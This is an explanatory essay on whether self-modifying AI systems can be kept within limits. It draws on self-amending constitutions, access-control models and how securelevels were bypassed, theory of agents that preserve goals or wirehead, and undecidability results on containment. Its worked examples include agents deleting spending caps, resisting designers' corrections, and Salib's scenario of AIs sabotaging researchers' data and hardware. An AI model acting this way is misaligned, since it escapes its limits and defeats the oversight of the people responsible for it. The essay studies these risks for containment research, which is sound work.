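Suppose each gate stays fixed while it approves its replacement, and each replacement allows 10% more spending. After eight replacements, the daily limit has risen from 100 to about 214. This satisfies both arguments, because every judgement had a stable criterion and every modification had a stable modifier. Neither author claims more than this stability within each step. Koch states that whatever serves as the criterion in one episode can become the target in a later one, and Perrier expects a superintelligent system to make its own evaluators open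 to revision. The strictness rule limits this drift because it also governs how each gate relates to an earlier one.

### Can an amendment clause amend itself?

Legal philosophers have argued over the same problem in constitutions. In 1969 the Danish philosopher of law Alf Ross argued that a constitution's amendment clause can't validly amend itself. Suber (1990), in *The Paradox of Self-Amendment*, gives the puzzle a whole book. In simplified form, Suber, in *Self-Application*, one of its chapters, presents Ross's argument as an inference:

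1. An amendment is valid if and only if it meets condition K₁, such as ratification by three-quarters of the states within seven years.
2. The new amendment clause has met K₁.
3. Therefore the new clause is valid, and an amendment is valid if and only if it meets condition K₂.

If K₁ and K₂ differ, the conclusion contradicts the first premise. Ross held that no valid rule can make a conflicting rule valid, so the new clause must get its authority from somewhere else. He proposed an unwritten, unchangeable rule above the constitution. This rule requires people to obey the existing authority until it names a successor, then to obey the successor, and so on. Like the fixed processor underneath a self-modifying program, the rule does not limit what the successors may do.

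The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart had answered an earlier version of the argument in 1964. He wrote that the two clauses don't conflict because they apply to different periods, with people using the old procedure until the new one replaces it. Ross replied that this removes the conflict in law but not in logic, because an inference doesn't depend on time, and a conclusion loses its support once a premise is withdrawn.

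In *Attempts to Dissolve the Paradox*, Suber agrees with Ross about the logic, unless someone works out a full logic of rules that change over time. But he thinks Ross is wrong about the law, because forty-seven American states have amended their own amendment clauses and no court has struck down any of these changes. In *The Inference and Acceptance Models of Legal Change*, Suber traces the authority of law to its acceptance by citizens and officials, who are free to accept a change that logicians find contradictory. This theory, like the answer about time, comes from Hart, and Suber considers it the better of the two. *Modelling Fundamental Legal Change* (2015) returns to time and argues that self-reference in legal change stands for a time dimension that basic logic can't express.

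For software, Hart's first answer is enough. A program's state belongs to a particular time, because the gate in round 1 determines what runs in round 2. "Gate 1 decides in round 1" doesn't contradict "gate 2 decides in round 2", even if the two gates would disagree about every proposal. So a gate can approve its own replacement without paradox, and the only difficulty is knowing what the replacement will accept.

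Hart also distinguished two kinds of unlimited power, which Suber applies to amendment clauses. A self-embracing power can be used against itself, so whoever holds it can give it up for good. A continuing power can't irrevocably limit or enlarge itself. Suber notes that it can therefore make only trivial changes to itself, such as renumbering the articles of the constitution. A gate that accepts only equivalent gates is likewise limited to trivial changes to itself, while one with self-embracing power could approve ending containment.

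Constitutions also show how a protective rule can fail in two steps. Suber's *Entrenchment, Self-Entrenchment, and Disentrenchment of the Amendment Clause Itself* gives the example "Neither rule R nor this sentence shall be amended". Without the words "nor this sentence", a legislature could repeal the sentence and then amend rule R. A gate that forbids changes to the spending cap but allows changes to itself can be bypassed in the same way.

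Suber's answer is harder to carry over to machines. A constitution can survive a contradictory amendment because judges and citizens stand outside the text and decide whether to accept the new clause as law. A processor just runs whichever gate the last accepted edit installed. The nearest equivalent to the judges and citizens would be operators who can refuse to run a new gate, and their refusal would be effective only if the system couldn't override it.

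## Computer security: permissions that change while the system runs

Operators can refuse to run a new gate only if something on the machine enforces their refusal. On an ordinary computer, the operating system does this. It records which users and programs may open which files, and running programs often change that record, for example when somebody creates a file or shares a folder. Access control, the study and design of such permissions, is the best-studied case of rules that programs can alter while they run.

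### The access matrix

*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) represents permissions as a table called the access matrix. It has a row for each subject (something active, such as a user or a running program) and a column for each object, such as a file. Subjects also count as objects, so they have columns too. Each cell lists the rights, such as *own*, *read*, *write* or *execute*, that the row's subject has to the column's object.

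Programs change the matrix through commands. A command tests whether certain rights are present and, if they are, carries out a short list of operations. There are only six operations: enter a right into a cell, delete a right, and create or destroy a subject or an object. Commands have no loops or branches, and they can't test whether a right is absent. An owner shares a file with this command:

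if *own* is in (owner, file), then enter *read* into (friend, file)

The matrix changes constantly, but the set of commands stays the same, like a modification protocol outside the write perimeter.

### Two users and one file

Suppose Sam owns a file called Data. He lets Joe write to it but not read it, as if it were a suggestion box. The system has commands that let an owner give anyone, including himself, the right to read, write or execute a file, and take these rights away. Another command creates a file and makes its creator the owner. Sam wants to know whether Joe can ever read Data.

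Joe can read Data if Sam gives him permission, but Sam isn't worried about that. Harrison and his co-authors therefore recommend deleting trusted subjects from the matrix before asking whether Joe could ever read Data. Once Sam is deleted, nobody owns Data. Only a file's owner can grant *read*, and the only command that enters *own* in the matrix does so for a new file. So nobody will ever own Data, and Joe will never read it. This is a proof by induction, with "nobody owns Data" as the invariant.

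Then an administrator notices that files get stuck when their owners leave the company, and adds a command:

if *write* is in (user, file), then enter *own* into (user, file)

Joe can now read the file after two commands.

| Step | Joe's rights to Data |
|---|---|
| Start | write |
| Joe claims ownership | write, own |
| Joe gives himself permission to read | write, own, read |

Each command is reasonable by itself. As with the purchasing agent's altered price axiom, inspecting the current state wouldn't have revealed the danger.

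### A Turing machine made of permissions

Harrison and colleagues proved that no program can correctly determine, for every matrix and every set of commands, whether a right can leak. They define a leak as a command entering a right into a cell that did not already contain it.

The proof builds a Turing machine out of permissions. A Turing machine has a tape divided into cells, each holding one symbol, and a head that reads one cell at a time. The machine is always in one of a finite number of states. Its rules have the form "in state q, if the cell contains X, write Y, move one cell left and switch to state p".

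In the matrix, each cell of the tape becomes a subject, and each subject owns the next one, which puts them in order. A subject's right to itself stands for the symbol in its cell. The machine's state becomes another such right, which belongs to the subject under the head, and the right *end* marks the last cell. If the tape reads W X Y Z and the machine is in state q at the second cell, the matrix looks like this:

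| | s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | s₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **s₁** | W | own | | |
| **s₂** | | X, q | own | |
| **s₃** | | | Y | own |
| **s₄** | | | | Z, end |

Each rule of the machine becomes a command. For the rule above, the command tests whether one subject owns another that has the rights X and q to itself. Here s₁ and s₂ pass the test. The command then deletes X and q from s₂'s cell, enters Y there, and enters p next to the W in s₁'s cell. These changes represent the machine writing Y and moving left. If the head runs off the right-hand end of the tape, another command creates a new subject with a blank symbol.

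At most one command can apply at each step, so the matrix has to reproduce the machine's steps exactly. The right that stands for the machine's final state leaks if and only if the machine reaches that state. No algorithm can determine for every Turing machine whether it will reach its final state, so none can determine for every set of permissions whether a right will leak.

Harrison and colleagues also used a universal Turing machine to construct a single set of commands for which no algorithm gives the right answer for every starting matrix. So even when the commands never change, there may be no general method for deciding whether a limit will hold. Fixing the rules lets people attempt a proof by induction, but they still have to find an invariant, and they may not succeed.

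Sam's question is narrower than the theorem's because it concerns one right to one file. Under the general definition, *read* leaks as soon as Joe creates a file of his own and lets himself read it. The 1976 paper included a method for converting one question into the other. Tripunitara and Li found in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited* that the conversion was faulty and replaced it with one that works. No algorithm can answer the narrower question in every case either.

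### Permissions simple enough to analyse

The theorem doesn't rule out proofs about particular systems, such as the one about Sam and Joe. Harrison and colleagues compare this with grammars for programming languages. No algorithm can decide for every grammar whether it is ambiguous, but people can write a grammar for a particular language and prove that the grammar is unambiguous.

An algorithm for leaks does exist if every command performs only one operation. Such a command can't create a subject and give it rights at the same time, so new subjects are initially indistinguishable, and one can stand in for all of them. Deletions don't help anyone obtain a right, because no command requires a right to be missing. According to the 1976 proof, the number of commands on the shortest route to a leak is therefore at most

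g × (|S| + 1) × (|O| + 1) + 1

where g is the number of different rights, and |S| and |O| are the numbers of subjects and objects at the start. With four rights, two users and one file, the limit is 4 × 3 × 4 + 1 = 49, because the users count as objects. A program can try every sequence up to that length. Tripunitara and Li found an error here too, because the analysis assumes that rights only accumulate, and they published a corrected proof. (By the original definition, taking away a right and giving it back counts as a leak.)

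Few real systems are this simple, since even creating a file takes two operations, one to create it and another to record its owner. Forbidding commands to create anything makes the question decidable, but the time needed probably grows exponentially with the size of the matrix. The question remains undecidable if commands can create things but can't delete rights, as Purdue University's *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model* notes, citing a later result by Harrison and Ruzzo.

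The take-grant model gets much better results by fixing a few particular commands. It represents permissions as a network of arrows, and a subject can do four things:

- **Take:** if Joe has the right *take* over Sam, Joe can acquire any right Sam has.
- **Grant:** if Sam has the right *grant* over Joe, Sam can give Joe any right that Sam has.
- **Create:** a subject can create something new and have any rights over it.
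- **Remove:** a subject can give up its own rights over something.

Suppose Sam can read Data, and the only link between the two users is that Sam has *take* over Joe. This seems to let rights pass only from Joe to Sam, but if both cooperate, Joe can still get to read the file:

1. Joe creates a box, with the rights *take* and *grant* over it.
2. Sam takes from Joe the right *grant* over the box.
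3. Sam grants the box the right to read Data.
4. Joe takes that right from the box.

So the direction of a link between two cooperating users makes no difference. To find out whether Joe can ever read Data, a program only has to check whether a chain of *take* and *grant* links, in either direction, connects him through other users to someone who can read it. Lipton and Snyder (1977), in *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security*, showed that this check takes time proportional to the size of the network, even though users can create any number of new things.

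*Foundational Results*, a chapter of Matt Bishop's textbook *Computer Security*, describes Minsky's and Sandhu's later work on the boundary between this easy case and the impossible general one. A designer should choose commands that make a proof possible. Anyone who later adds a command for convenience, as Sam's administrator did, has to redo the proof.

### System Z

In a take-grant system, users decide what to share. Military organisations want some limits to hold regardless of what users decide. Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, began work on a model for this purpose. Every subject has a clearance and every file has a classification, on a scale such as Unclassified, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. In simplified form, the system is in a secure state if three conditions hold:

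- No subject reads a file classified above its clearance ("no read up").
- No subject working at one level writes to a file at a lower level ("no write down").
- The access matrix permits all current access.

The ban on writing down protects against hostile programs. An officer with a Secret clearance might run a game that secretly copies files. The game can read what the officer can read, but it can't put the copies anywhere an uncleared person could read them.

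Bell and LaPadula's Basic Security Theorem states that if a system starts in a secure state, and every change leads from one secure state to another, the system stays secure. McLean's *A Comment on the "Basic Security Theorem" of Bell and LaPadula* (1985) showed that the theorem is no reason to trust their model, although people had treated it as one. McLean reversed the model's rule about writing, so that a program could copy secrets into unclassified files (his example was the *Washington Post*), and proved the same theorem for the reversed model. The proof is a standard induction, so it works for whatever property the designer chose, including a bad one.

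McLean's *Reasoning About Security Models* (1987) then described System Z, which starts in a secure state and has only one kind of action. Whenever a subject asks for access to an object, the system lowers every subject and every object to the lowest level, enters the permission into the matrix, and grants the request. All three conditions still hold, because nobody can read up or write down when everything is at the same level, and the matrix permits the access. System Z therefore satisfies the theorem, yet it lets any subject access any object.

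The purchasing agent's gate failed in the same way after its price axiom changed. System Z's conditions refer to the current labels, so the system can satisfy them by changing the labels. If the conditions referred to the original labels, System Z would violate them the first time an uncleared subject asked for a Secret file.

McLean concluded that a definition of security has to restrict changes as well as states. Under his proposal, a single action can't both change labels and grant access, which rules out System Z. But a system could still lower a file's label while nobody had the file open, then grant access in the next step. McLean acknowledged this gap and thought his definition was still too lax about changing labels.

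### Strong and weak tranquility

The usual answer to System Z is the tranquility principle, which restricts changes to labels. Strong tranquility means that labels never change while the system operates. Weak tranquility allows some changes. Bell (1988), in *Concerning "Modeling" of Computer Security*, defines it as allowing an object's label to change only when an authorised subject explicitly requests it. Ross Anderson, in the *Multilevel Security* chapter of his textbook *Security Engineering*, defines it as labels never changing in a way that violates a defined policy.

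Bell and McLean disagreed about whether the model had always included tranquility. Bell pointed to the 1973 report, which contains the principle. McLean was judging a 1976 version that doesn't mention the principle and has a rule for changing the labels of objects. Both were right about the text they cited, but it is worrying that experts could disagree about whether such an important rule was part of the standard model.

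Bell also argued that lowering every label can be sensible. He imagined a computer that soldiers carry on their backs near the front. If the enemy is about to capture them, the computer overwrites all its files and then marks the empty files as unclassified. In the model, the overwriting is ordinary writing, and only the mass downgrade is unusual. Because the model doesn't represent what the files contain, this case is indistinguishable in it from System Z. The example is a good argument against banning mass downgrades in every system, but it also means that somebody has to check that the files are empty.

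Strong tranquility, under which labels never change, makes proofs easier, but McLean thought it would be too restrictive for practical use. Many systems, for example, start a program at a low level and raise it when the program opens a more sensitive file. According to *Multilevel Security*, a program that has opened a Top Secret file can then no longer write to its own Secret temporary files, and without careful design everything may end up at the highest level. A gate that can only get stricter can likewise block legitimate work and end up at its strictest setting.

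Weak tranquility is less rigid, but its guarantee depends on the rule for approving changes. If that rule lets an authorised program lower labels, anyone who takes over the program can lower them too.

### A security level that only goes up

The BSD family of operating systems, which descends from the University of California, Berkeley's version of Unix, uses a stricter approach called securelevels. In traditional Unix, the superuser, or root, can do almost anything, so an intruder who becomes root controls the machine. The securelevel is a number in the kernel, the core of the operating system, that limits even root. The details vary, but OpenBSD's *securelevel* and NetBSD's *secmodel_securelevel* describe roughly these levels:

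| Level | Use | Main restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | Permanently insecure | The system doesn't raise its level at startup |
| 0 | Startup and maintenance | Root can still remove protective flags from files |
| 1 | Normal operation | Nobody can remove those flags, write to kernel memory or write directly to a disk in use |
| 2 | High security | Nobody can write directly to any disk, change the firewall rules or set the clock back |

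The flags in the table can mark a file as immutable, so that even root can't change or delete it. The ban on writing directly to a disk also protects the file, since an intruder could otherwise alter its contents without going through the file system.

Root can raise the level at any time, but according to FreeBSD's *security* (2024), no process can lower it. OpenBSD and NetBSD make an exception for init, the first process the kernel starts. To edit an immutable file, an administrator therefore has to take the system down, usually by restarting it, and make the change at level 0. Restarting also lets people undo a level they set too high.

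### How securelevels failed in practice

The main weakness is the period during startup before the level goes up. Some startup tasks won't work at a higher level, so the system raises it fairly late. Suppose an intruder becomes root at level 1 and can't change the immutable files, but finds an unprotected startup script. The intruder adds a line to it and waits for the next restart. The machine then runs that line at level 0, where root can remove any flag.

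To prevent this, according to NetBSD, administrators must make every program that runs at level 0, and every file such a program uses, unchangeable at the higher levels. This includes the kernel and all shell scripts. A restart helps only if everything that runs during it was outside the write perimeter of the system that ran before.

Few administrators go that far, because they would have to take the machine down for every small change to a configuration file. FreeBSD's *Security* warns that maintenance would become a nightmare and that securelevels usually give a false sense of security. FreeBSD's 2024 manual page adds that locking too many files can make intrusions harder to notice, since altered files are often the first sign of one.

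Root could also get around the restrictions while the system ran. The Register's *How not to respond to a security advisory* (2006) reported that on several systems, root could make another file appear in place of an immutable one. The original stayed intact, but programs that looked for it got the replacement. NetBSD wasn't affected, because its highest securelevel doesn't let anyone attach new file systems. OpenBSD's leader, Theo de Raadt, declined to fix the problem and called securelevels "useless". The column argued that OpenBSD should then remove them, since people might rely on a feature its own developers didn't believe in.

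According to OpenBSD's manual page, another exception is the built-in kernel debugger, which can change the securelevel, so administrators who want the limit to hold also have to disable access to the debugger. The page also states that its list of securelevel effects may be incomplete. The rule that the level can only rise was simple and sound, but intruders could get around it in several ways without lowering the level.

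### Rules that are not permissions

These results apply to self-modifying AI only if its rules are explicit and the system can act only through a component that enforces them. Security engineers call such a component a reference monitor. As *Multilevel Security* explains, the idea comes from a study by James Anderson for the US government, which wanted mechanisms that were simple enough to verify and would rarely change. L3M's permission tokens fit this description fairly well. A designer could list the tokens in an access matrix and try to prove that no sequence of changes gives an agent access to the network.

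An agent's memories and weights are as hard to capture in a matrix as in a grammar. A matrix can record that the agent may write to its memory file, but not how a new entry will affect the model. Harrison and his co-authors deliberately left general computation out of their formal model, so their theorem concerns who has which rights, not what anyone does with them. For example, a proof that Joe will never have the right to read Data doesn't prevent Sam from reading it to him over the phone. Rice's theorem, a separate result, rules out a general method for deciding how arbitrary programs behave.

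Mediation is also hard to achieve. The reference monitor was meant to be small enough to check completely, but *Multilevel Security* notes that in practice the part people have to trust often includes the whole kernel and quite a few of the programs around it.

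## Whether an agent would choose to keep its own rules

Software that enforces a limit probably has gaps if it is too large to check completely, and a capable agent with a reason to get past the limit may find them. Containment would be easier if the agent had no such reason. Several researchers have argued that an agent able to change any of its rules would still choose to keep some of them. This argument is strongest for the agent's goal and may not apply to a limit that somebody else imposed.

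### Omohundro's chess robot

Omohundro (2008) argues in *The basic AI drives* that advanced AI systems of almost any design will tend to protect their goals. He calls such tendencies drives, meaning that they will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them.

His standard example is a robot that values only winning games of chess. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), someone tries to change its utility function so that it also values checkers. Like a Gödel machine, the robot judges the change by the function it has now. A future self that also valued checkers would play less chess, so the robot resists the change.

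In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro describes three exceptions, all of which arise because a utility function takes up physical space in a machine. An agent might have a strange goal about the stored function itself, such as keeping its value at zero. It might delete parts of a very large function that it never expects to need. Or it might add a preference for revenge, even when revenge would set back its other goals, and show rivals the new function so that they leave it alone. He later added cases in which an agent changes its goals under pressure, such as a defeated military system that accepts some new goals because its enemies would otherwise destroy it.

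Omohundro also thought that forbidding self-modification was hopeless. If a change serves an agent's goals, the agent will treat any barrier as a problem to solve. A fixed layer around the agent's outputs can stop workarounds such as an interpreter or a second agent, but the agent's goals still affect how hard it searches for gaps in that layer.

### Three ways to value the future

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned Omohundro's argument into theorems and found that it fails for some agents. In their model, an agent acts at each step t and receives an observation in return. The history h lists everything that has happened so far, and the utility function u gives each history a score from 0 to 1. A policy determines the agent's next action from the history. Each action has two parts:

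aₜ = (ǎₜ, uₜ₊₁)

Here ǎₜ is what the agent does in the world, and uₜ₊₁ is the utility function it will have at the next step. The agent keeps its current utility function by choosing uₜ₊₁ = uₜ. A parallel version of the model lets the agent choose its next policy directly. Both versions let the agent make any modification at any time, which deliberately exaggerates what real agents can do.

The agent picks the action with the highest expected value:

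value = E[u(hₜ) + γu(hₜ₊₁) + γ²u(hₜ₊₂) + …]

The number γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later steps count for less. For an agent that can modify itself, this formula is ambiguous. It doesn't specify whether the present or the future utility function scores the later steps, or whether the present or the future policy will choose the later actions. Everitt and his co-authors consider three kinds of agent:

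- A **hedonistic** agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then.
- An **ignorant** agent scores the future with its present utility function, and predicts that its present policy will go on choosing its actions whatever it changes.
- A **realistic** agent also uses its present utility function, but predicts that the modified version of itself will choose the actions.

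### Ten games of chess

The paper's example is an agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. Because of a bug, the agent can also type a command that makes its utility function return 1 whatever happens.

Suppose, for example, that the agent has ten games left and counts them equally. With its present utility function, it wins 60% of its games. After the rewrite, it has no reason to play well and wins 5%. As it plays its next game, it can either keep its utility function or rewrite it, and the rewrite would take effect from the second game.

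| Agent | Value of keeping | Value of rewriting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 10 × 0.6 = 6 | 10 × 1 = 10 | Rewrites |
| Ignorant | 10 × 0.6 = 6 | 10 × 0.6 = 6 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 10 × 0.6 = 6 | 0.6 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.05 | Keeps |

The hedonistic agent expects ten perfect scores because its new function will award them. The ignorant agent predicts that it will play as well as ever, so the rewrite makes no difference to its calculation. Only the realistic agent works out that its successor would lose nearly every game and that this would be bad by its present standard.

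Everitt and colleagues prove that switching to a utility function that always returns 1 is an optimal choice for a hedonistic agent. They also prove that an ignorant agent is indifferent between modifications, so it may damage itself by accident. In their model, a Mars rover that drives into a rock and breaks its computer has modified itself. Finally, they prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every later policy it adopts also chooses actions that are optimal under its first utility function.

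The last proof is by induction. An agent whose current policy is optimal won't install a successor that would do worse after any possible observation, because keeping the original policy would have a higher value. The successor is therefore optimal too, and the same reasoning applies to its own successor. An earlier result in Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) assumed that an agent modifies itself only for a strict gain. In the newer theorem, the agent can break ties in any way, and its modifications are still harmless by its own standard. The agent can still adopt faster code that makes the same decisions.

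### What the theorem assumes

The theorem is about an ideal agent that knows exactly what each modification will do. An agent that misjudges a modification could lose its goal despite having every reason to keep it.

Another assumption is that what happens in the world depends on the agent's actions and never directly on its modifications. This excludes Omohundro's agent that adopts a taste for revenge, because the new utility function works only if rivals read it and react. It also excludes the Simpleton Gambit, which Orseau and Ring (2011) introduced in *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*. LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* explains that an agent is offered more reward than it could get in any other way if it first makes itself unable to do anything except one default action. An agent that maximises utility accepts, because keeping its rules was only a means to a high score.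 If it was wrong about the offer, it can't do anything about it afterwards.

The theorem covers changes to the utility function but not to the information that goes into it. In the chess example, the utility function is based on a reward shown on the screen. A realistic agent won't replace the function, but it may well reprogram the chessboard to show wins that didn't happen.

### Ring and Orseau's delusion box

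Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, study this kind of cheating by giving an agent a "delusion box", a device it can program to change its observations before they reach it. Their agents are variations on AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable environment it might be in and needs more computation than any real machine could do.

An agent that maximises reward will program the box to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step. It doesn't have to be certain that the box exists. Let P be the probability that it does, and r the average reward the agent expects without using it. Using the box is worth at least P per step, and not using it is worth at most P × r + (1 − P). The agent will therefore use the box once

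P > 1/(2 − r)

If honest work earns 0.5 on average, the agent starts cheating by the time it is two-thirds sure.

Ring and Orseau then put the agent's code inside the environment, where both the agent and its surroundings can rewrite it. The agent now has unlimited reward and can lose it only if something changes its code. In a simplified case where the only alternative code is a "simpleton" that always does the same thing, they show that this agent's best strategy is the same as that of an agent that aims only to keep its original code. They argue for most of their results without fully proving them.

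This survival agent keeps its own rules more reliably than any other agent, but it would be very hard to contain. Its goal does not include the task its designers gave it, and it has a reason to stop anyone, even the people responsible for it, from editing its code.

Ring and Orseau also consider agents that seek a goal, correct predictions or knowledge. The first two would use the box too. The knowledge-seeking agent wouldn't, because it learns nothing from observations it wrote itself, and Ring and Orseau suggest that it may be the most suitable kind of agent for general AI. It behaves as its designers intended, but an agent built to learn as much as possible has no particular reason to respect limits on where it looks.

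### Salib's argument that AIs would avoid improving themselves

The realistic agent can compare its successor's goals with its own because it has an explicit utility function. A neural network's goals are spread over billions of parameters that nobody can yet read. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that this would make a capable AI afraid to improve itself. (He uses words like "fear" as metaphors for how such a system would act.)

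Salib, a law professor, starts from the usual argument that a more capable AI with different goals would threaten humans, and points out that such an AI would threaten a less capable AI too. Suppose an AI trained to make paper clips has learned to value bending metal into paper-clip shapes. It trains a more capable successor on the same objective. The successor discovers that casting is faster and learns to value casting instead. The successor is better at the original objective, but it is a disaster for the first AI, which values bending. The first AI would face the same risk if it retrained itself rather than building a separate machine.

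Whether an AI stops for this reason depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger, and giving an improved version the goals it wants. Salib considers all six orders and thinks recognising the danger is easiest, since most people can follow the argument, while very few can advance AI research and nobody has solved alignment. An AI would then understand the risk before it could improve itself, and would wait until it had solved alignment. He therefore predicts that, "at least if AIs have their way", progress will level off at roughly human ability.

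The argument has several weak points, some of which Salib concedes:

- Some improvements carry little risk of changing goals. Salib accepts that faster hardware is a fairly safe case, although he thinks a great increase in speed might still alter an AI's priorities. An AI could also make temporary copies of itself and delete them after each task.
- The argument covers only systems that weigh what a change will do to their goals. People can use narrow tools to improve AI, and such tools have nothing to fear. Many coding agents modify themselves simply because their designers told them to.
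- An AI that solves alignment for itself loses its reason to wait, and might even accept its own replacement gladly.
- People may go on improving AI whatever existing systems prefer. Salib suggests that AIs could respond by corrupting researchers' data, adding bugs to their code or damaging their hardware.

Salib presents the last possibility as a way for AIs to save humanity from building something worse, but it would also be a serious failure of containment.

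His argument gives the least protection to the rules that containment most depends on. An AI has a reason to be careful about retraining its network, because retraining might change its goals. Deleting a spending limit from a settings file leaves those goals unchanged, so the fear of a hostile successor gives the AI no reason to hesitate.

### When a goal is a reason to remove a limit

A Gödel machine rewarded for each item delivered might remove its own spending cap, and a realistic agent has the same reason to do so. Suppose the purchasing agent is realistic and its utility is the number of items delivered over the next ten days. It can buy 5 items a day within the limit and 10 without it. It can leave the limit alone or delete it with effect from tomorrow:

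keep the limit: 10 × 5 = 50 items
delete the limit: 5 + 9 × 10 = 95 items

The agent deletes the limit. Its goal is the same before and after, so it has behaved as Omohundro would expect. The theorem about realistic agents doesn't protect the limit either, because it guarantees only that later versions will do as well as possible by the first utility function, which here means delivering as many items as they can.

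Everitt and his co-authors describe a similar case. Designers often make a learning agent try actions that look inferior so that it doesn't settle too early on a wrong picture of the world. These experiments usually lower the utility the agent expects, so a realistic agent may rewrite itself to stop exploring. Like the exploration rule, a spending limit is something the designers added for their own reasons, and it only hinders the agent in pursuing its goal.

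The designers might therefore put the limit into the goal. Since a large enough gain can outweigh a fixed penalty, they might make the utility zero if spending ever passes 100 in a day. The agent would then gain nothing by deleting the limit in order to overspend. But an agent that maximises expected utility will still risk overspending. Suppose a plan delivers 95 items if the supplier grants a discount, and breaks the limit if the supplier refuses. If p is the chance of a refusal, the plan is worth (1 − p) × 95, which is more than 50 whenever p is below about 47%, so the agent would accept nearly even odds of breaking the limit.

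### Guarding a goal against its own designers

Another drawback of putting a limit into the goal is that the agent will then protect the limit from everyone. Suppose the company notices that its storeroom is full and wants to change the agent's goal to delivering only what people need, about 2 items a day. Under the present goal, accepting the change is worth 5 + 9 × 2 = 23 items, and preventing it is worth 50. The agent therefore has a reason to prevent the change even if doing so means making 26 fewer deliveries.

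Everitt and his co-authors acknowledge that if the first utility function is wrong and the designers want to change it, a realistic agent will resist. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) makes the same point about systems meant to learn their values gradually. Most sets of values give an agent reason to block any further update, and an agent that learns while it works has plenty of opportunities to interfere. This complicates any plan to change the rules offline, because the agent has to let people stop it first.

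Researchers disagree about how strongly real systems would resist correction. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) objects that showing self-preservation to be useful for one goal doesn't show that it serves everything an agent values. A purchasing agent might care about both deliveries and following the finance department's instructions, and its response to a correction would depend on how much weight it gave each. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats human override as an obstacle to almost any goal that requires the agent to keep running. It also reports that an analysis by the philosopher Gallow still finds biases towards preserving one's desires and keeping options open. Such biases give operators good reason to expect some resistance, but they are too weak to guarantee that an agent will leave its rules alone.

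An agent that never considers that it might be corrected has no reason to resist correction. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* summarises work by Langlois and Everitt on agents whose actions a person may override. Some standard learning methods produce agents that ignore this possibility and accept the override. The drawback is that the ignorant agent in the chess example was indifferent because of a similar ignorance. Foresight keeps an agent from damaging itself by accident, but it also lets the agent predict what it would lose by being corrected.

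*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) tries to keep an agent's foresight but remove its resistance to changes of goal, by constructing goals that lead it to accept updates. The agent should have no reason to prevent or cause a change of goal. To test whether it has a reason to cause one, the paper caps the value of the future under the new goal at its value under the old one, so that the agent can never gain from the change. If this cap would alter the agent's best actions, the agent had a reason to cause the change.

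An agent that accepts correction might still build another that doesn't. The paper therefore defines a goal as recursively corrigible if it accepts updates and gives the agent reason to create only agents whose goals are also recursively corrigible. Like the invariants in earlier proofs, this property has to pass from each version to the next. The definition requires knowing which actions create agents without the property, and for a system that constantly writes software, identifying those actions could be as hard as checking its successors directly. Designers would also have to train a network to have the constructed goal, and the network, like Salib's paper-clip maker, may learn to value something else.

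## What a fixed gate still cannot guarantee

If designers can't rely on an agent's goals to keep its limits in place, they can put the gate outside the write perimeter. If this works, every successor has to pass the same test for as long as the system exists. The test can still give wrong verdicts, because no gate that always reaches a verdict can be right about what every program will do.

### Rice's theorem and the halting problem

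In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that if some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no program that always finishes can correctly identify which ones do in every case. A program's behaviour here means the output it gives for each input. Questions about a program's text are often easier to answer. For example, a gate can count a successor's lines or look for a forbidden command. But containment depends on behaviour, so Rice's theorem applies to it.

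The theorem follows from the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop when it runs on a given input. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no program can answer this correctly in every case. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, turned his result into an argument about AI. They imagine a perfect checker that reads any program and its input and reports whether running the program would harm people. They then describe a program called HaltHarm, which takes an arbitrary program T and an input I and does two things:

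1. It runs T on I, cut off from the outside world.
2. It does something that harms people.

HaltHarm reaches the harmful step only if T halts on I, so it is harmful exactly when T halts on I. We could therefore use a perfect checker to solve the halting problem by running it on HaltHarm. The halting problem is unsolvable, so a perfect checker can't exist. Rice's theorem has much the same proof, with any other behaviour in place of harm.

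Alfonseca and his co-authors conclude that nobody can fully contain a superintelligence, an agent far more intelligent than the best human minds. They assume that it could run any program and that at least one operation available to it is harmful.

Alfonseca and colleagues' conclusion depends on how they define containment. They call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it whenever there is reason to predict harm "and allows it otherwise". A gate that blocked everything would not meet this definition, and neither would one that occasionally blocked a harmless program. So they have shown that no gate can both block every harmful program and allow every harmless one. A designer who only wants the limit to hold needs just the first property, soundness. They also write that the best anyone can hope for is a small but positive error rate. That is true if blocking a harmless program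 counts as an error, but a cautious gate can make only that kind of error.

### Building one program that is provably contained

As with access matrices, an impossibility theorem about all programs doesn't rule out proofs about particular ones. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) makes this objection and argues that developers should build AIs that can be proved aligned, even though many others can't be proved aligned or misaligned. The purchasing agent that can only choose a batch size from 0 to 5 is a simple example of a system with a proof.

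Alfonseca and his colleagues accept that people can predict some programs, and that formal verification works for things like train scheduling. They doubt that it could work for a superintelligence, because a machine that helps with epidemics or climate change would need a general-purpose programming language and something like the state of the world as its input, and current proof methods can't handle either. This is a reasonable doubt about how useful a provably contained system would be, but it isn't a theorem, and it assumes that the proof has to be about the intelligent program. A proof that the bank caps the agent's payments, for example, would be about the bank's software.

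The 2024 paper also recommends building AIs that always halt, because this would make their alignment decidable. Always halting is enough for a single input, since the gate can run the program and check the result, but not if the limit has to hold for infinitely many inputs. Suppose that on day n the purchasing agent runs some unrelated program for n steps, then orders 10 items if that program has stopped and 3 if it hasn't. The agent halts every day, but to determine whether it will ever overspend, the gate would have to determine whether the unrelated program will ever stop, which is the halting problem again. Designers would also have to limit the number of days or find a proof that covers all of them.

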